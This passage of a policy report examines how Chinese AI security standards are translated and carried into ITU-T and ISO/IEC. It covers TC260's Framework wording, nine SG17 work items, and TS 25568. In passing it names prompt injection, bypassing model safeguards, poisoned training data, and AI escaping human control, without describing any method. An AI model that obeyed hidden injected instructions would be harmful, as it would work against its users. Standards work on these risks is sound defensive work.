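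The word "Safety" in the Framework's English title makes it easy to find for people abroad who work on accidents and loss of control. The Framework covers those subjects, but it also covers chip supplies and ideological security, which few of them would look for under that title.

The opening sentence on principles shows a larger shift. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, it uses *anquan* five times. The first two uses are in a set phrase from Chinese diplomacy about a common and sustainable vision of security and in the call to give development and security equal weight. The other three concern AI itself: its risks, the responsibilities of those involved, and the aim of safe and reliable technology. The English text of version 1.0 has the same five elements, but TC260 used "security" for the first two and "safety" or "safe" for the rest. A Chinese reader sees AI risk as part of the state's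 general concern with security. The English text largely loses this connection because it seems to move from foreign policy to engineering.

The passage on supply chains is milder in English. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using 技术垄断 (technology monopolies) and 出口管制 (export controls) to block the global AI supply chain. The English text of version 1.0 refers to "technology barriers" and "export restrictions", and says only that certain countries "may use" them. TC260 could have sharpened the Chinese in the two years between these versions, but the rest of the sentence matches almost word for word, so the translation is the more likely cause. Elsewhere in the English text, TC260 tells AI providers to comply with "export control requirements". The English therefore has a neutral term for the rules that providers must follow and a more critical one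 for the measures that TC260 condemns, whether or not this was deliberate.

Some differences look like plain inconsistency. In the English table of contents of version 3.0, the category that TC260 added in 2025 appears as "secondary" risks in one chapter and "derivative" risks in the next, although the Chinese uses 衍生 in both. "Secondary" could make the risks sound less important, which is probably not intended, since the category includes AI escaping human control. The word "management" is also misspelled on the same page.

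None of these differences changes what a company should do, partly because the Framework contains few firm requirements. But they make it risky to trace TC260's influence by searching for English phrases, because a foreign drafter could borrow an idea from the Chinese text without using the words "safety" or "derivative".

### How a national standard gets an official English version

TC260 supplied its own English translation of the Framework, but national standards go through a more formal translation process. SAC first issues a plan with one table of Chinese standards to be written or revised and another of foreign-language versions. Each translation has a project number beginning with W, an English title, a responsible committee and the organisations that will translate it, which are often those drafting the Chinese standard. The committee organises a technical review of the translation,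 and SAC publishes it as the official version.

SAC can order an English version of a standard before the Chinese text is finished. In a notice of 30 July 2026, SAC (cited under its Chinese name, 国家标准委, 2026) ordered 397 recommended standards and, at the same time, English versions of 41 of them, or about one in ten. The 41 cover subjects such as silicon wafers, bus frames, brazing metals and ceramic taps, and none comes from TC260. The notice was the seventh of its kind in 2026, so another batch may have included a TC260 translation.

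On 27 June 2026, SAC ordered 29 mandatory standards and one English version, a translation of TC260's standard for AI agents (国家标准委, 2026). The translation is project W20260711, and its title is *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*. China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre will draft the Chinese standard and translate it. They have 18 months, until the end of 2027, to complete the Chinese standard. The notice sets no separate deadline for the English version.

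The English title of the agent standard could mislead someone who compares TC260's documents. It uses "general" where the Chinese has 基本要求, "basic requirements". The same Chinese words appear in the title of TC260's standard for generative AI services, where they are usually translated as "basic security requirements". "Basic" fits a mandatory standard better, because it suggests a minimum that everyone must meet, while "general" suggests a broad overview.

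Working Group 9, TC260's new group on AI security, discussed two further translation projects in spring 2026. SESEC lists one as GB/T 45652-2025, a security specification for the data used in pre-training and fine-tuning generative AI. (Pre-training is the first, general stage of a model's training, and fine-tuning adapts the model afterwards.) The other has no number, and its title differs only in leaving out fine-tuning. It could be a separate standard, a duplicate, or a mistaken reference to the specification on data annotation, which TC260 developed alongside the one on training data.

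Neither project appears in SAC's June and July notices, but this doesn't mean SAC rejected them. Every translation in those notices is of a Chinese standard ordered in the same notice, whereas GB/T 45652 dates from 2025 and so would need a separate order. The evidence shows only that the translations were on the working group's agenda.

### Which documents foreigners can read

Unofficial translations fill some of the gaps. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates many Chinese policy documents, published an English version of TC260-003, the technical document on generative AI. SESEC gives English titles for many drafts but usually not the full text.

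| Document | Status in China | English version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Non-binding guidance | Official, from TC260 |
| TC260-003, generative AI services | Technical document | Unofficial, by CSET |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI services | Recommended standard | No official version known |
| GB/T 45652-2025, training data | Recommended standard | Translation project in Working Group 9 |
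| Data annotation for generative AI | Recommended standard | No official version known |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Mandatory standard | No official version known |
| Security of AI agents | Mandatory standard, in preparation | Official version ordered in June 2026 |
| Chatbots that imitate human companions | Mandatory standard, in preparation | Title only, from SESEC |
| Grading the security of AI applications | Draft | Title only, from SESEC |

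The official English versions are most complete for TC260's least demanding documents. All three versions of the Framework are available in English, but they don't specify how many test questions a Chinese chatbot must answer or what share of the answers may be unsafe. Those details are in the standard for generative AI services.

### What the translations are for

The Framework is best suited to informing foreign policymakers. TC260 uses it to address governments and international organisations, and publishes the English version together with the Chinese. State media then promote it in English, sometimes overstating its authority. For example, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed version 3.0 to "the Chinese government" rather than to a standards committee.

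Some of the intended readers have noticed the English versions. SESEC offers them to its European readers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from a CSET project, includes a copy of the TC260 text and marks it as an editors' pick. The entry describes the Framework as "enacted", which could lead a hurried reader to mistake it for law.

The translated standards are more likely meant to help foreign companies comply with Chinese rules. Any company that offers AI agents in China will have to follow the mandatory standard. Many foreign firms have Chinese staff who can read the original, and some sit on Working Group 9, but their engineers and lawyers at headquarters may need an English text.

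Compliance doesn't fully explain SAC's choice. The June notice also orders mandatory standards for woodworking machines, farm machinery and electric wheelchairs. Foreign manufacturers who sell these in China will have to comply too, yet SAC ordered no English versions of those standards. The notice gives no reason for choosing the agent standard over the other 28. CAC, which proposed the standard, may want to show other countries an early set of binding rules for agents, or the drafters may have offered to translate it.

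A translation can also serve as a draft for an international proposal. ISO/IEC expects a proposer to provide a draft, and a finished English standard would save most of that work. GB/T 45652 is a plausible candidate because it is a specification on a narrow subject. The Framework is a poor candidate because a committee would have to turn its aims into requirements before anyone could test a product against them. It could still supply a list of risks for a guidance document.

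So far no public document connects the translation projects to a proposal. The dates don't suggest a connection either, since the generative AI proposals of 2024 and 2025 came before these projects. An institute can translate a clause and propose it abroad without waiting for an official English version, so the lack of one doesn't show that TC260's requirements stayed within China.

No foreign law or published international standard appears to cite the Framework, perhaps partly because of its form. A legislator who cites a standard normally wants requirements that a court or inspector can apply, and version 1.0 has hardly any. TC260 has also replaced the text every year, so a law that cited version 1.0 would already be two versions behind. A ministry could still use the Framework's list of risks in its own guidance without mentioning TC260.

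## Generative AI and large-model security proposals in ITU-T Study Group 17

Since 2024, SG17 has accepted at least nine work items on generative AI and large models that Chinese organisations proposed or support. These organisations are telecom operators, phone makers, internet companies, the research institute CAICT, and MIIT. TC260, CAC and CESI are not among them. Some of the companies, such as China Mobile, also draft standards in TC260 and could bring TC260's requirements into SG17, but confirming that they did would require reading the texts.

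### The nine work items

In ITU's work item codes, the prefix X marks a planned Recommendation and XSTR marks a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. In the table, CICT is the China Information Communication Technologies Group, a state-owned telecom equipment maker, and Soonchunhyang is a university in South Korea.

| Work item | Proposers and supporting members | Entered the programme | Route | Latest status |
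|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.2213, security guidelines for generative AI application services | Proposer: China Unicom. Supporters: China, Alibaba, China Unicom, Soonchunhyang | March 2024 | TAP | Determined in June 2026, not yet approved |
| X.GenAI-FT, security guidelines for fine-tuning generative AI models | Proposers: Ant Group, CICT, MIIT, vivo. Supporters: the same four and Broadcom Europe | April 2025 | AAP | Under study, due March 2027 |
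| X.sg-GenAId, security guidelines for the generative AI data life cycle | Supporter: China Unicom | September 2025 | AAP | Third revised draft, August 2026 |
| X.sim-gAI, managing security incidents in generative AI services | Proposers: CICT, MIIT, vivo, Soonchunhyang. Supporters: China Unicom, China Mobile, Alibaba, Ant Group, Soonchunhyang | December 2025 | TAP | First revised draft, September 2026 |
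| X.LLMCC, large-model data security based on confidential computing | First proposers: Alibaba, CAICT. Supporters: Alibaba, CAICT, vivo, OPPO, ZTE | December 2025 | TAP | Under study, due December 2027 |
| X.rg-dis, data interaction security in training and using generative AI | Proposers and supporters: China Mobile, China Unicom | December 2025 | TAP | Second revised draft, August 2026 |
| XSTR.AI-GSB, security benchmarks for foundation models | Proposers: CAICT, China Mobile | December 2025 | Agreement at a meeting | Agreed in June 2026 |
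| X.scm-llm, security control methods for large-model data | Supporters: China Mobile, CAICT | April 2026 | TAP | Under study, due early 2028 |
| X.seg-AI, security evaluation guidelines for AI technology | Supporters: China Mobile, CAICT, Alibaba | April 2026 | TAP | Under study, due early 2028 |

Three of the nine have a known supporter from outside China. Soonchunhyang University backs X.2213 and X.sim-gAI, and Broadcom Europe, part of the American chip and software company, backs X.GenAI-FT.

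Soonchunhyang University was one of the proposers in ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025). Heung Youl Youm, a Soonchunhyang professor who chaired SG17 until 2024, is one of the editors in ITU's *Guidelines for security incident management of generative artificial intelligence services* (2025), so an experienced foreign expert is helping to write the text. But the university's support doesn't commit the Korean government. Soonchunhyang also works with partners outside China, and ITU's figures for April 2025 include a contribution it made with several African countries.

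Broadcom was not among the proposers of the fine-tuning item in March 2025. ITU's *Security guidelines for fine-tuning generative AI model* (2025) lists the company as a supporting member by the time SG17 had accepted the item in April. Broadcom is close to the committee's leadership. Arnaud Taddei represents both Broadcom and SG17 in TelecomTV's *What’s the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*. Broadcom may want the standard, or it may have wanted to help a proposal through the meeting.

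A list of supporting members can also leave out the organisations that propose and draft the text. CICT, MIIT and vivo proposed X.sim-gAI, but its list names four other Chinese companies and none of these three. MIIT and CICT submitted the revised draft that became ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026).

Few people edit these texts. Zhiyuan Hu of vivo edits three of the nine, and Yong Sun of Alibaba edits two of them as well as the watermarking text X.2210. X.scm-llm and X.seg-AI share two editors, Junzhi Yan and Feng Zhang, and Mi Cao edits both X.rg-dis and X.sg-GenAId. Counting work items therefore overestimates how many Chinese specialists are involved.

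Four of the items also overlap. ITU's *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Life Cycle* (2025) follows data through seven stages, from planning to disposal. X.rg-dis covers a model's input and output data, and X.LLMCC covers protecting data while a computer processes it. ITU's *Security control methods for data of large language models* (2026) covers leaks, theft and tampering during development and use. A single body planning a set of exports would probably have merged some of these. It seems more likely that several companies each pursued their own project, perhaps because Chinese ministries count international projects.

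### X.2213, on generative AI services

X.2213 is the oldest of the nine and the closest to becoming a Recommendation. ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.sgGenAI* (2024) dates China Unicom's contribution to 7 February 2024, about two weeks before SG17 met. ITU held a workshop on generative AI security and privacy the day before that meeting, so the committee was already paying attention to the subject when the proposal arrived. According to ITU's *Mar24 summary* (2024), SG17 accepted 54 new work items.

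ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024) presents its guidelines as a way to operate generative AI services securely. It covers risks that affect any AI system, such as attacks on its data or model, and risks specific to generative AI services, including hostile instructions in a prompt, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and false answers.

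ITU lists China, Alibaba, China Unicom and Soonchunhyang as the supporting members of X.2213 in both the current entry and the one from the study period that ended in 2024, *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Application Service*. Other members may still have influenced the text, since they can comment on a draft without joining the list.

SG17 formally determined X.2213 on 10 June 2026, the date given in the programme entry. A note in ITU's summary of the June meeting instead records that a working party determined the text on 2 April. According to ITU's summary of the April meeting, one of SG17's four working parties agreed that day to put the text forward for determination in June.

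The editors issued a new version of the April text on 9 June, which ITU's *Determination* (2026) lists, and SG17 determined that version the next day. Only ITU members can open the April and June files, so outsiders can't see what changed.

ITU then asked member states whether SG17 may consider the text for approval. The consultation, number 143 in ITU's *Circulars*, covers 19 texts. The list dates it to 4 June, six days before the determination, probably because staff reserved the number that day. By late November the list contained no notice that SG17 had approved X.2213, which is expected because SG17's next full meeting runs from 18 to 29 January 2027. Any member state present at that meeting can still block the text.

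### X.2210, on digital watermarking

A Chinese-backed text can still fail after reaching the stage that X.2213 has reached. X.2210 gives guidance on digital watermarks, which are often invisible marks that software embeds in a file so that someone can later trace or authenticate it. ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* lists Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile as the supporting members. The main examples are tracing leaked data and protecting live video, and AI-generated content is only one of the uses, so X.2210 is not simply an international version of China's rules on labelling AI content.

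ITU registered X.2210 and X.2213 on the same day in March 2024, but SG17 determined X.2210 on 11 December 2025, six months before X.2213. ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026) opened the consultation of member states on X.2210 and ten other texts, with replies due by 20 May 2026. The usual 70 per cent test applied. The reply form had separate boxes for each text, so a government could refuse X.2210 and accept the other ten. ITU asked governments that refused to explain why and suggest changes.

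On 10 June SG17 approved the other ten texts but not X.2210. ITU's *TSB Circular 142* (2026) records the result as "Not approved", but neither the circular nor the meeting summary gives a reason or names an objector.

ITU's notice presents X.2210's failure as a decision that SG17 reached at its plenary, which suggests that the draft had passed the 70 per cent test and ran into difficulty at the meeting. The experts were also still rewriting it, probably in response to comments. ITU's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) shows one version from 31 May, the day before the meeting opened, and further revisions on 4 and 5 June.

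After that, a government may still have objected. Or the changes may have become too large to approve immediately, since under ITU's rules a study group is supposed to wait if a revision would greatly alter a text's purpose. In that case, X.2210 could return after more work. The companies behind it may even have agreed to the delay.

Such failures are rare at SG17 but not new. At its full meetings in April 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, SG17 approved 25 texts under TAP and failed to approve only X.2210. In early 2024, however, it approved five and failed to approve three. One unexplained case can't show that other countries resist Chinese texts in particular.

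### How proposals change on the way in

SG17 can also change a proposal before accepting it. On 20 November 2025, China Mobile and China Unicom submitted *Proposal for new work item X.if-dis* (ITU, 2025), which called for an "Implementation Framework" for protecting data that enters and leaves a generative AI model. When SG17 accepted the item three weeks later, its title had changed to "Requirements for guidelines" and its code to X.rg-dis.

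An implementation framework would set out how a company should build its protection, while "requirements for guidelines" suggests something less direct, such as what good guidance should contain. The proposers gave up less than the change of title suggests. ITU's *Requirements for guidelines for data interaction security in training and inference stages* (2025) still describes a system with separate modules for checking training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs, plus a fourth module to support the other three.

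X.LLMCC lost more of its scope. Alibaba and CAICT first proposed it in August 2025 (ITU, *Proposed new work item on X.sg-LLMCC Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence systems*, 2025). In November, they and vivo proposed a version limited to data security for large language models (ITU, *Proposed new work item on X.LLMCC*, 2025), which SG17 accepted in December. Its scope covers only data, but its summary also includes safeguards for hardware and models, which remain from the broader plan.

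ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.GenAI-Finetune* (2024) shows the fine-tuning item's original title from August 2024, which referred to fine-tuning models for specialised uses in information and communication technology. SG17 didn't add the item to its programme then. In March 2025, Ant Group, CICT, MIIT and vivo proposed it again in ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2025), with a broader title that dropped the reference to specialised uses. SG17 accepted it the following month.

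*The 2nd revised baseline text for X.sg-GenAId* (ITU, 2026) shows that China Unicom's item on the data "life cycle" changed after acceptance and, by May 2026, had become one on data "processing". The proposal had taken its life cycle from an existing ISO/IEC standard, so the new title may be an attempt to avoid duplicating that standard.

The benchmark for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products, ended up as a technical report. CAICT and China Mobile had asked for one from the start, as the title of ITU's *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) shows, so this is not another case of members weakening a proposal. The report took about six months, and both Recommendations that SG17 determined from the programme of early 2024, X.2213 and X.2210, have taken longer.

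A technical report can also lead to a Recommendation. In December 2025 SG17 agreed a technical report on evaluating the security of AI technology. Four months later one of its working parties accepted X.seg-AI, a planned Recommendation on the same subject. ITU's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026) describes measures and test methods for an AI system's data, model and environment. SG17 also agreed a technical report and then accepted a planned Recommendation on the security of AI in connected devices. CAICT and China Mobile may therefore later propose a Recommendation on benchmarks that builds on the agreed report.

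### What one accepted proposal contains

ITU restricts most of these proposals to its members, but the full form and first draft of X.LLMCC are public. SG17 sent both in February 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The covering letter, ITU's *LS on SG17 new work item X.LLMCC* (2026), was for information only.

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on a network, but a computer usually has to decrypt the data to use it, and then the operator of a cloud service may be able to read it. Special hardware can instead keep the data in an isolated area that the operator can't see into. Under the draft, which SG17 circulated as ITU's *Output* (2025), a company that trains a model on someone else's hardware would proceed as follows:

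1. The company writes down which machines, software versions and settings it will accept.
2. Before sending any data, it asks the remote machine for cryptographic proof that it meets those conditions.
3. If the proof is valid, the company releases the keys that decrypt the data and the model.
4. The machine trains the model inside the isolated area.
5. The company checks that the finished model carries a signature and that records link it to an approved machine.

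Similar rules protect users' prompts and the model's answers once the service is running. The draft lists seven threats to the model's training and six to its use, including a dishonest cloud administrator, poisoned training data and model theft. All of them concern attacks or leaks. The proposers cited European and Californian privacy law as reasons for a common standard. They listed related standards from ITU, ISO/IEC and the IETF but none from TC260.

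Although the title describes the draft as guidelines, many clauses use "shall" for what a company must do. If the draft became a Recommendation with this wording, a company could therefore fail to comply with it. The draft is also rough. It defines "is required to" as the marker of a strict requirement, but mostly uses "shall" instead, and in two places has "shall to". The approval route is given as "TAAP", perhaps through a hasty change from AAP to TAP.

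To show that the technology has a market, the proposers cited products from Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia as well as Alibaba. However, all five supporting members are Chinese, and all five editors work for Chinese organizations, three at Alibaba, one at CAICT and one at vivo. The American products show that the subject matters outside China, but not that the companies behind them want this text. ITU's *Guidelines for large language model data security based on confidential computing* (2025) still listed only the Chinese supporters in January 2026.

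The X.LLMCC proposal also compares its text with five existing or planned standards and explains how it differs from each. For example, it argues that X.2213 would give general guidance on generative AI services, while X.LLMCC would deal with protection through hardware. This comparison helps answer the objection that SG17 already has a project on the subject.

According to the document's one sentence on the discussion, the experts "discussed carefully" the contribution from Alibaba and its partners and agreed to start the work. That sentence doesn't show whether anyone had doubts or how many of those present knew the technology.

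### The new Question on AI security

ITU-T uses the word "Question" for both a subject of study and the group of experts who work on it. Until late 2025, most of SG17's AI items belonged to Question 7, on the security of applications. In December 2025, SG17 created Question 16 for AI security. At the same meeting, according to ITU, it closed a temporary group on AI security strategy and agreed a technical report on the subject. ITU (2026) told member states in April that ITU-T's advisory group had adopted SG17's changes to its Questions in January 2026.

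Question 16 quickly drew more new proposals than any other Question, with 18 of the 71 work items that SG17 accepted in June 2026. These included X.scm-llm and X.seg-AI. SG17 also moved several older items, including X.LLMCC, X.rg-dis and X.sg-GenAId, from Question 7 to Question 16.

This matters for Chinese proposals because the default route is TAP in Question 16 but AAP in Question 7. Of the 18 items that Question 16 received in June, 12 are planned Recommendations and six are technical reports. All 12 Recommendations will follow TAP, so governments will have a formal chance to refuse any of them before SG17 approves it. Companies can still propose AI work to other Questions, and they do. ITU's *Contributions* (2026) lists at least six new Chinese proposals on AI for the Chongqing meeting, and only one of the six is for Question 16. The subjects include generated audio, digital humans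 and marketing by telecom operators.

The new group is also working on ideas from outside China. At the same meeting, India proposed two items for Question 16, one on tracing the origin of AI-generated data and one on verifying AI models. The group's co-rapporteurs also presented a longer-term plan, which appears in ITU's *Temporary Documents* (2026) as a vision for "2028 and Beyond".

### Acceptance rates and China's share of the work

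China and South Korea have been the two main sources of papers for SG17 since at least April 2025. The figures below cover all security subjects, not just AI, and include papers that revise existing drafts as well as new proposals. ITU appears to divide joint papers among their authors, which would explain the fractions.

| Meeting | Contributions | From China | From South Korea | New work items accepted |
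|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 189 | 83 (44%) | 67 (35%) | 40 |
| December 2025 | 221 | 84.5 (38%) | 75.5 (34%) | 55 of 65 proposed (85%) |
| June 2026 | 221 | 72.6 (33%) | 78.3 (35%) | 71 of 78 proposed (91%) |

China's share fell by about a quarter in 14 months, and by June 2026 South Korea was contributing more than China. The two countries together supplied 73 per cent of the papers at the three meetings. The United States supplied about 1 per cent. Britain was more active, and its contributions rose from 5.5 to 18.5. In June 2026 people from 54 countries took part, but fewer than half of those countries contributed a paper.

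ITU doesn't break down acceptance rates by country, but the overall rates are so high that most Chinese proposals very probably succeed. If China's share of the proposals in June 2026 was the same as its share of contributions, it made about 26 of the 78. Even if all seven that failed were Chinese, SG17 would have accepted 19 of the 26, or 73 per cent. The same calculation for December gives 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent.

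With rates this high, acceptance is weak evidence that other members like a proposal. SG17 accepts work by consensus, so a country with no interest in a subject can stay silent. The leadership also has no obvious wish to be stricter, and its summaries list the acceptance rates as a success under "Quality".

Members also have little time to examine each proposal. During the drafting sessions from 30 March to 1 April 2026, Question 7 received 30 papers, worked on 28 existing items and agreed to start 11 new ones, including X.scm-llm and X.seg-AI. The full study group could have overturned those decisions in June. ITU reports that members reopened half of that week's results but modified only a tenth, and all 20 work items the working parties had accepted, across all Questions, entered the programme.

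Members can also reject a draft more easily later because acceptance is not a promise to publish. Those who doubt a proposal can let it start, ask for changes during development, and object at the end. X.2210 passed two stages before it failed at the third. SG17 rarely drops work before that point. At the three meetings, it started 166 items and discontinued three.

Determination is better evidence than acceptance because members have had a full text to criticise by then. When SG17 made its decision on X.2213, no objection was strong enough to stop the text. A foreign editor, as on X.sim-gAI, is even better evidence of active interest, since editing takes work.

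Proposals from other countries can have narrow backing too. ITU's *Guidelines for Preventing and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* lists only India and its state telecom research centre, C-DOT, as supporting members. But the technical report in ITU's *AI security management framework* has support from governments in several regions (Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia). The nine Chinese items have no known foreign government backers.

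## Generative AI risk and AI security work in ISO/IEC

China leads one ISO/IEC project on generative AI risk, TS 25568, a technical specification on addressing risks in generative AI systems. It became a committee draft in May 2026. The project belongs to SC 42, the AI subcommittee, rather than SC 27, for which TC260 prepares China's position. In SC 27, people from other countries lead the known AI projects. Chinese experts have joined some of these as co-editors, but there are no known AI proposals from Chinese experts there.

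### TS 25568 from proposal to committee draft

SAC's proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), has a circulation date of 8 April 2024 and names Qing An of Alibaba as the proposed project leader. SAC asked for a technical specification, a lighter format than an international standard, and a 24-month schedule. It wanted SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which David Filip of Ireland convenes, to write the text.

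By 26 June 2024, before the proposal went to a ballot, the working group had replaced one outline with another. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) lists the project as registered on 6 October 2024 under the number 25471. The ballot opened three weeks later under the number 25568. The title and scope are identical, and no ballot is recorded under the first number, so the new number looks like an administrative change rather than a second attempt after a defeat.

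The proposer changed too, to SC 42 itself, according to the ballot form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The form's contact is Heather Benko, the subcommittee's manager at ANSI, the American standards institute. Her name does not indicate American support, because ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. But SC 42 probably would not have made a proposal that most of its members disliked. Qing An remained the proposed project leader.

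| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | SAC's proposal form |
| 26 June 2024 | Outline in the working group on trustworthiness |
| 6 October 2024 | Registration as 25471 |
| 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025 | Ballot on the proposal, as 25568 |
| 21 July 2025 | Registration as an approved work item |
| 8 May 2026 | Committee draft |

The last two dates come from later versions of the project's entry, ISO/IEC (2025) and ISO/IEC (2026). ISO's own page still lists the committee draft as the current stage. The usual eight-week comment period would have ended in early July 2026. The next step is either another committee draft or the ballot on a draft technical specification.

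SAC planned a committee draft for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. The draft came almost nine months late, mostly because work started late. SAC had expected a first meeting in January 2025, but ISO/IEC registered the start of work in July. The committee draft then took between nine and ten months, where SAC had allowed seven. This modest overrun is, on its own, little evidence of a dispute over the content. If the remaining stages take as long as SAC planned, publication will slip to about October 2027.

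The six months between the ballot and the start of work are harder to explain. SC 42 may have been dealing with comments from the ballot or waiting for its April 2025 plenary.

The scope in the 2026 entry is still the one SAC wrote in April 2024. It covers the objectives to consider when identifying risks, the sources of risk, the people who face them, and guidance on analysing and treating them. Several of the Chinese proposals to ITU-T, by contrast, changed their title or subject before they were accepted. But in June 2024 the chapters on risk analysis, risk treatment and controls contained only headings, so the working group has had to write about half of the document since then.

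### What is known of the ballot

The vote count and the national bodies' comments do not appear to be public. The ballot must have succeeded, because SC 42 could not have started the work otherwise. The project record from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, gives the start date as 12 February 2025. That is three weeks after voting closed, so SC 42 probably knew the result within weeks.

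If the rules in force in January 2025 set the same minimum of five countries as the current edition, at least four countries besides China voted yes and promised experts for the work. TS 25568 therefore very likely has broader national support than any of the nine Chinese items in SG17, which have no known foreign government backers. Alibaba is also behind several of those items.

The ballot's success doesn't show who those countries were or what they wanted. A country can vote for a proposal because it likes the draft, because it wants a standard on the subject and expects to rewrite the draft, or because it wants its experts to take part in the drafting. Only the comments would show which motive applied.

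### A TC28 project that leaves security to SC 27

The Chinese experts behind TS 25568 work through TC28's AI subcommittee, and TC260 has no known role in the project. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists completing and publishing TS 25568 among the next steps for the subcommittee's working group on trustworthy AI. Another of the subcommittee's groups wants to turn more Chinese standards into international ones and to prioritize adopting suitable international standards in China.

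CESI, which runs the secretariats of both national committees, organises much of this work. On 8 April 2026 it held a symposium in Beijing on international AI standards, with more than 30 senior figures and experts from research institutes and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) mentions officials from MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce, but none from CAC, which chairs TC260. CESI's staff could still pass TC260's ideas to the SC 42 experts.

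TS 25568 also leaves security, TC260's own subject, to SC 27. The ballot form compares the proposal with 16 ISO/IEC standards and projects and explains what it would add to each or take from it. For example, ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to manage AI risks in general but doesn't list the risks particular to generative AI, so TS 25568 would list them. SC 42 planned to refer to ISO/IEC 27090 for security threats and ISO/IEC 27091 for privacy, both of which are SC 27 projects.

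One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a chatbot reads. SAC's June 2024 outline lists resistance to such attacks among the objectives of a generative AI system. It places the risk in the stage when the system is in use, and names the AI provider, the data provider and the customer as the parties concerned. Readers would have to consult 27090 to learn how to stop the attack. TC260 could therefore affect this part of TS 25568 indirectly, through the comments on 27090 that it prepares for SAC.

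In December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud presented the working group on trustworthy AI with a proposal for a Chinese national standard on generative AI risks. They had also contributed to TS 25568 and based the Chinese draft on its framework. But according to SESEC, one of them said the international specifications were unlikely to work directly in China. The changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count even as a modified adoption of the ISO/IEC text.

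The contributors to TS 25568 plan to rewrite it for use in China. This suggests that the international text had become general enough, or different enough from Chinese rules, to need substantial changes, and that it is not simply a Chinese requirement in English.

The framework appeared in the ISO/IEC draft first, though Chinese experts helped put it there. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard quickly, even before the international one. If they succeed, readers who go by publication dates could wrongly conclude that ISO/IEC borrowed from China's national standard.

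### The "world's first" claim

SAMR gave no project number for the generative AI guideline it singled out in November 2026, but the description it gave fits only TS 25568 among known projects. Xinhua reported that SAMR called the guideline "the world's first international standards proposal targeting generative AI governance".

As worded, SAMR's claim is wrong because it overlooks an earlier proposal from a Chinese state-owned company. China Unicom proposed X.2213, on the security of generative AI services, to ITU-T on 7 February 2024, two months before the date on SAC's form for TS 25568 and almost nine months before the ISO/IEC ballot on TS 25568 opened.

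X.2213 also covers false answers, which are not a security problem in the ordinary sense, so SAMR could draw only a thin distinction by replying that X.2213 is about security and TS 25568 about governance. TS 25568 does cover more, such as fairness and copyright, but anyone who defines "governance" narrowly enough to exclude X.2213 is choosing the definition to fit the claim.

TS 25568 may well have been the first proposal in ISO/IEC on the risks of generative AI. When SAC circulated its form, SC 42 was already working on generative AI, but on an amendment that added terms to its AI vocabulary. An Indian expert's proposal on the quality of generative AI output went to a ballot on 11 November 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, 2024), two weeks after the ballot on TS 25568 opened.

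SAMR also said that China had "jointly developed" the guideline with other countries. This makes the guideline sound finished, but at the last recorded stage it was a committee draft, and members could still ask SC 42 to delete whole chapters. "Jointly" is fair, since the project needed experts from several countries to start, but it also means that China can't claim the whole text as its own.

### Who leads AI security work in SC 27

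ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including how to detect and reduce them. ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy in AI systems and machine learning models, and is meant to help organisations identify risks, judge their consequences and decide how to treat them.

Neither ISO/IEC 27090 nor 27091 had a Chinese editor in October 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) lists Milan Patel of the United Kingdom as the only editor of 27090. For 27091 it lists Lenora Zimmerman of the United States, with Byoung Moon Chin of South Korea and Antonio Kung of France as co-editors. Patel was also editing a text on machine learning for SC 42 at the time, so the two subcommittees shared an editor.

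ISO/IEC 27090 was well ahead of TS 25568. SC 27 planned to send 27090 to the enquiry ballot in December 2024 and publish it in May 2025. The privacy standard was slower, and SC 27 gave it nine more months because of "unforeseen circumstances", moving publication to November 2026. Chinese experts could comment on both texts, but those comments are not public either.

SC 27's working group on security evaluation has started three more AI projects. ISO/IEC 15408, often called the Common Criteria, sets out how laboratories evaluate the security of IT products, and the group wants to extend this method to products that contain AI. The table lists the editors of all five projects, as recorded in the latest of these records.

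| Project | Subject | Lead editor | Co-editors from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Milan Patel, United Kingdom | None listed |
| 27091 | Privacy in AI systems | Lenora Zimmerman, United States | South Korea, France |
| 25240, preliminary | Evaluating AI-based technology | Jade Stewart, United States | Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, Norway |
| 25959 | Rating the effort an attack on deep learning requires | Naruki Kai, Japan | Japan, United States, South Korea, China |
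| 26160 | Extending the Common Criteria to AI functions | Arnold Abromeit, Germany | United States, South Korea, China |

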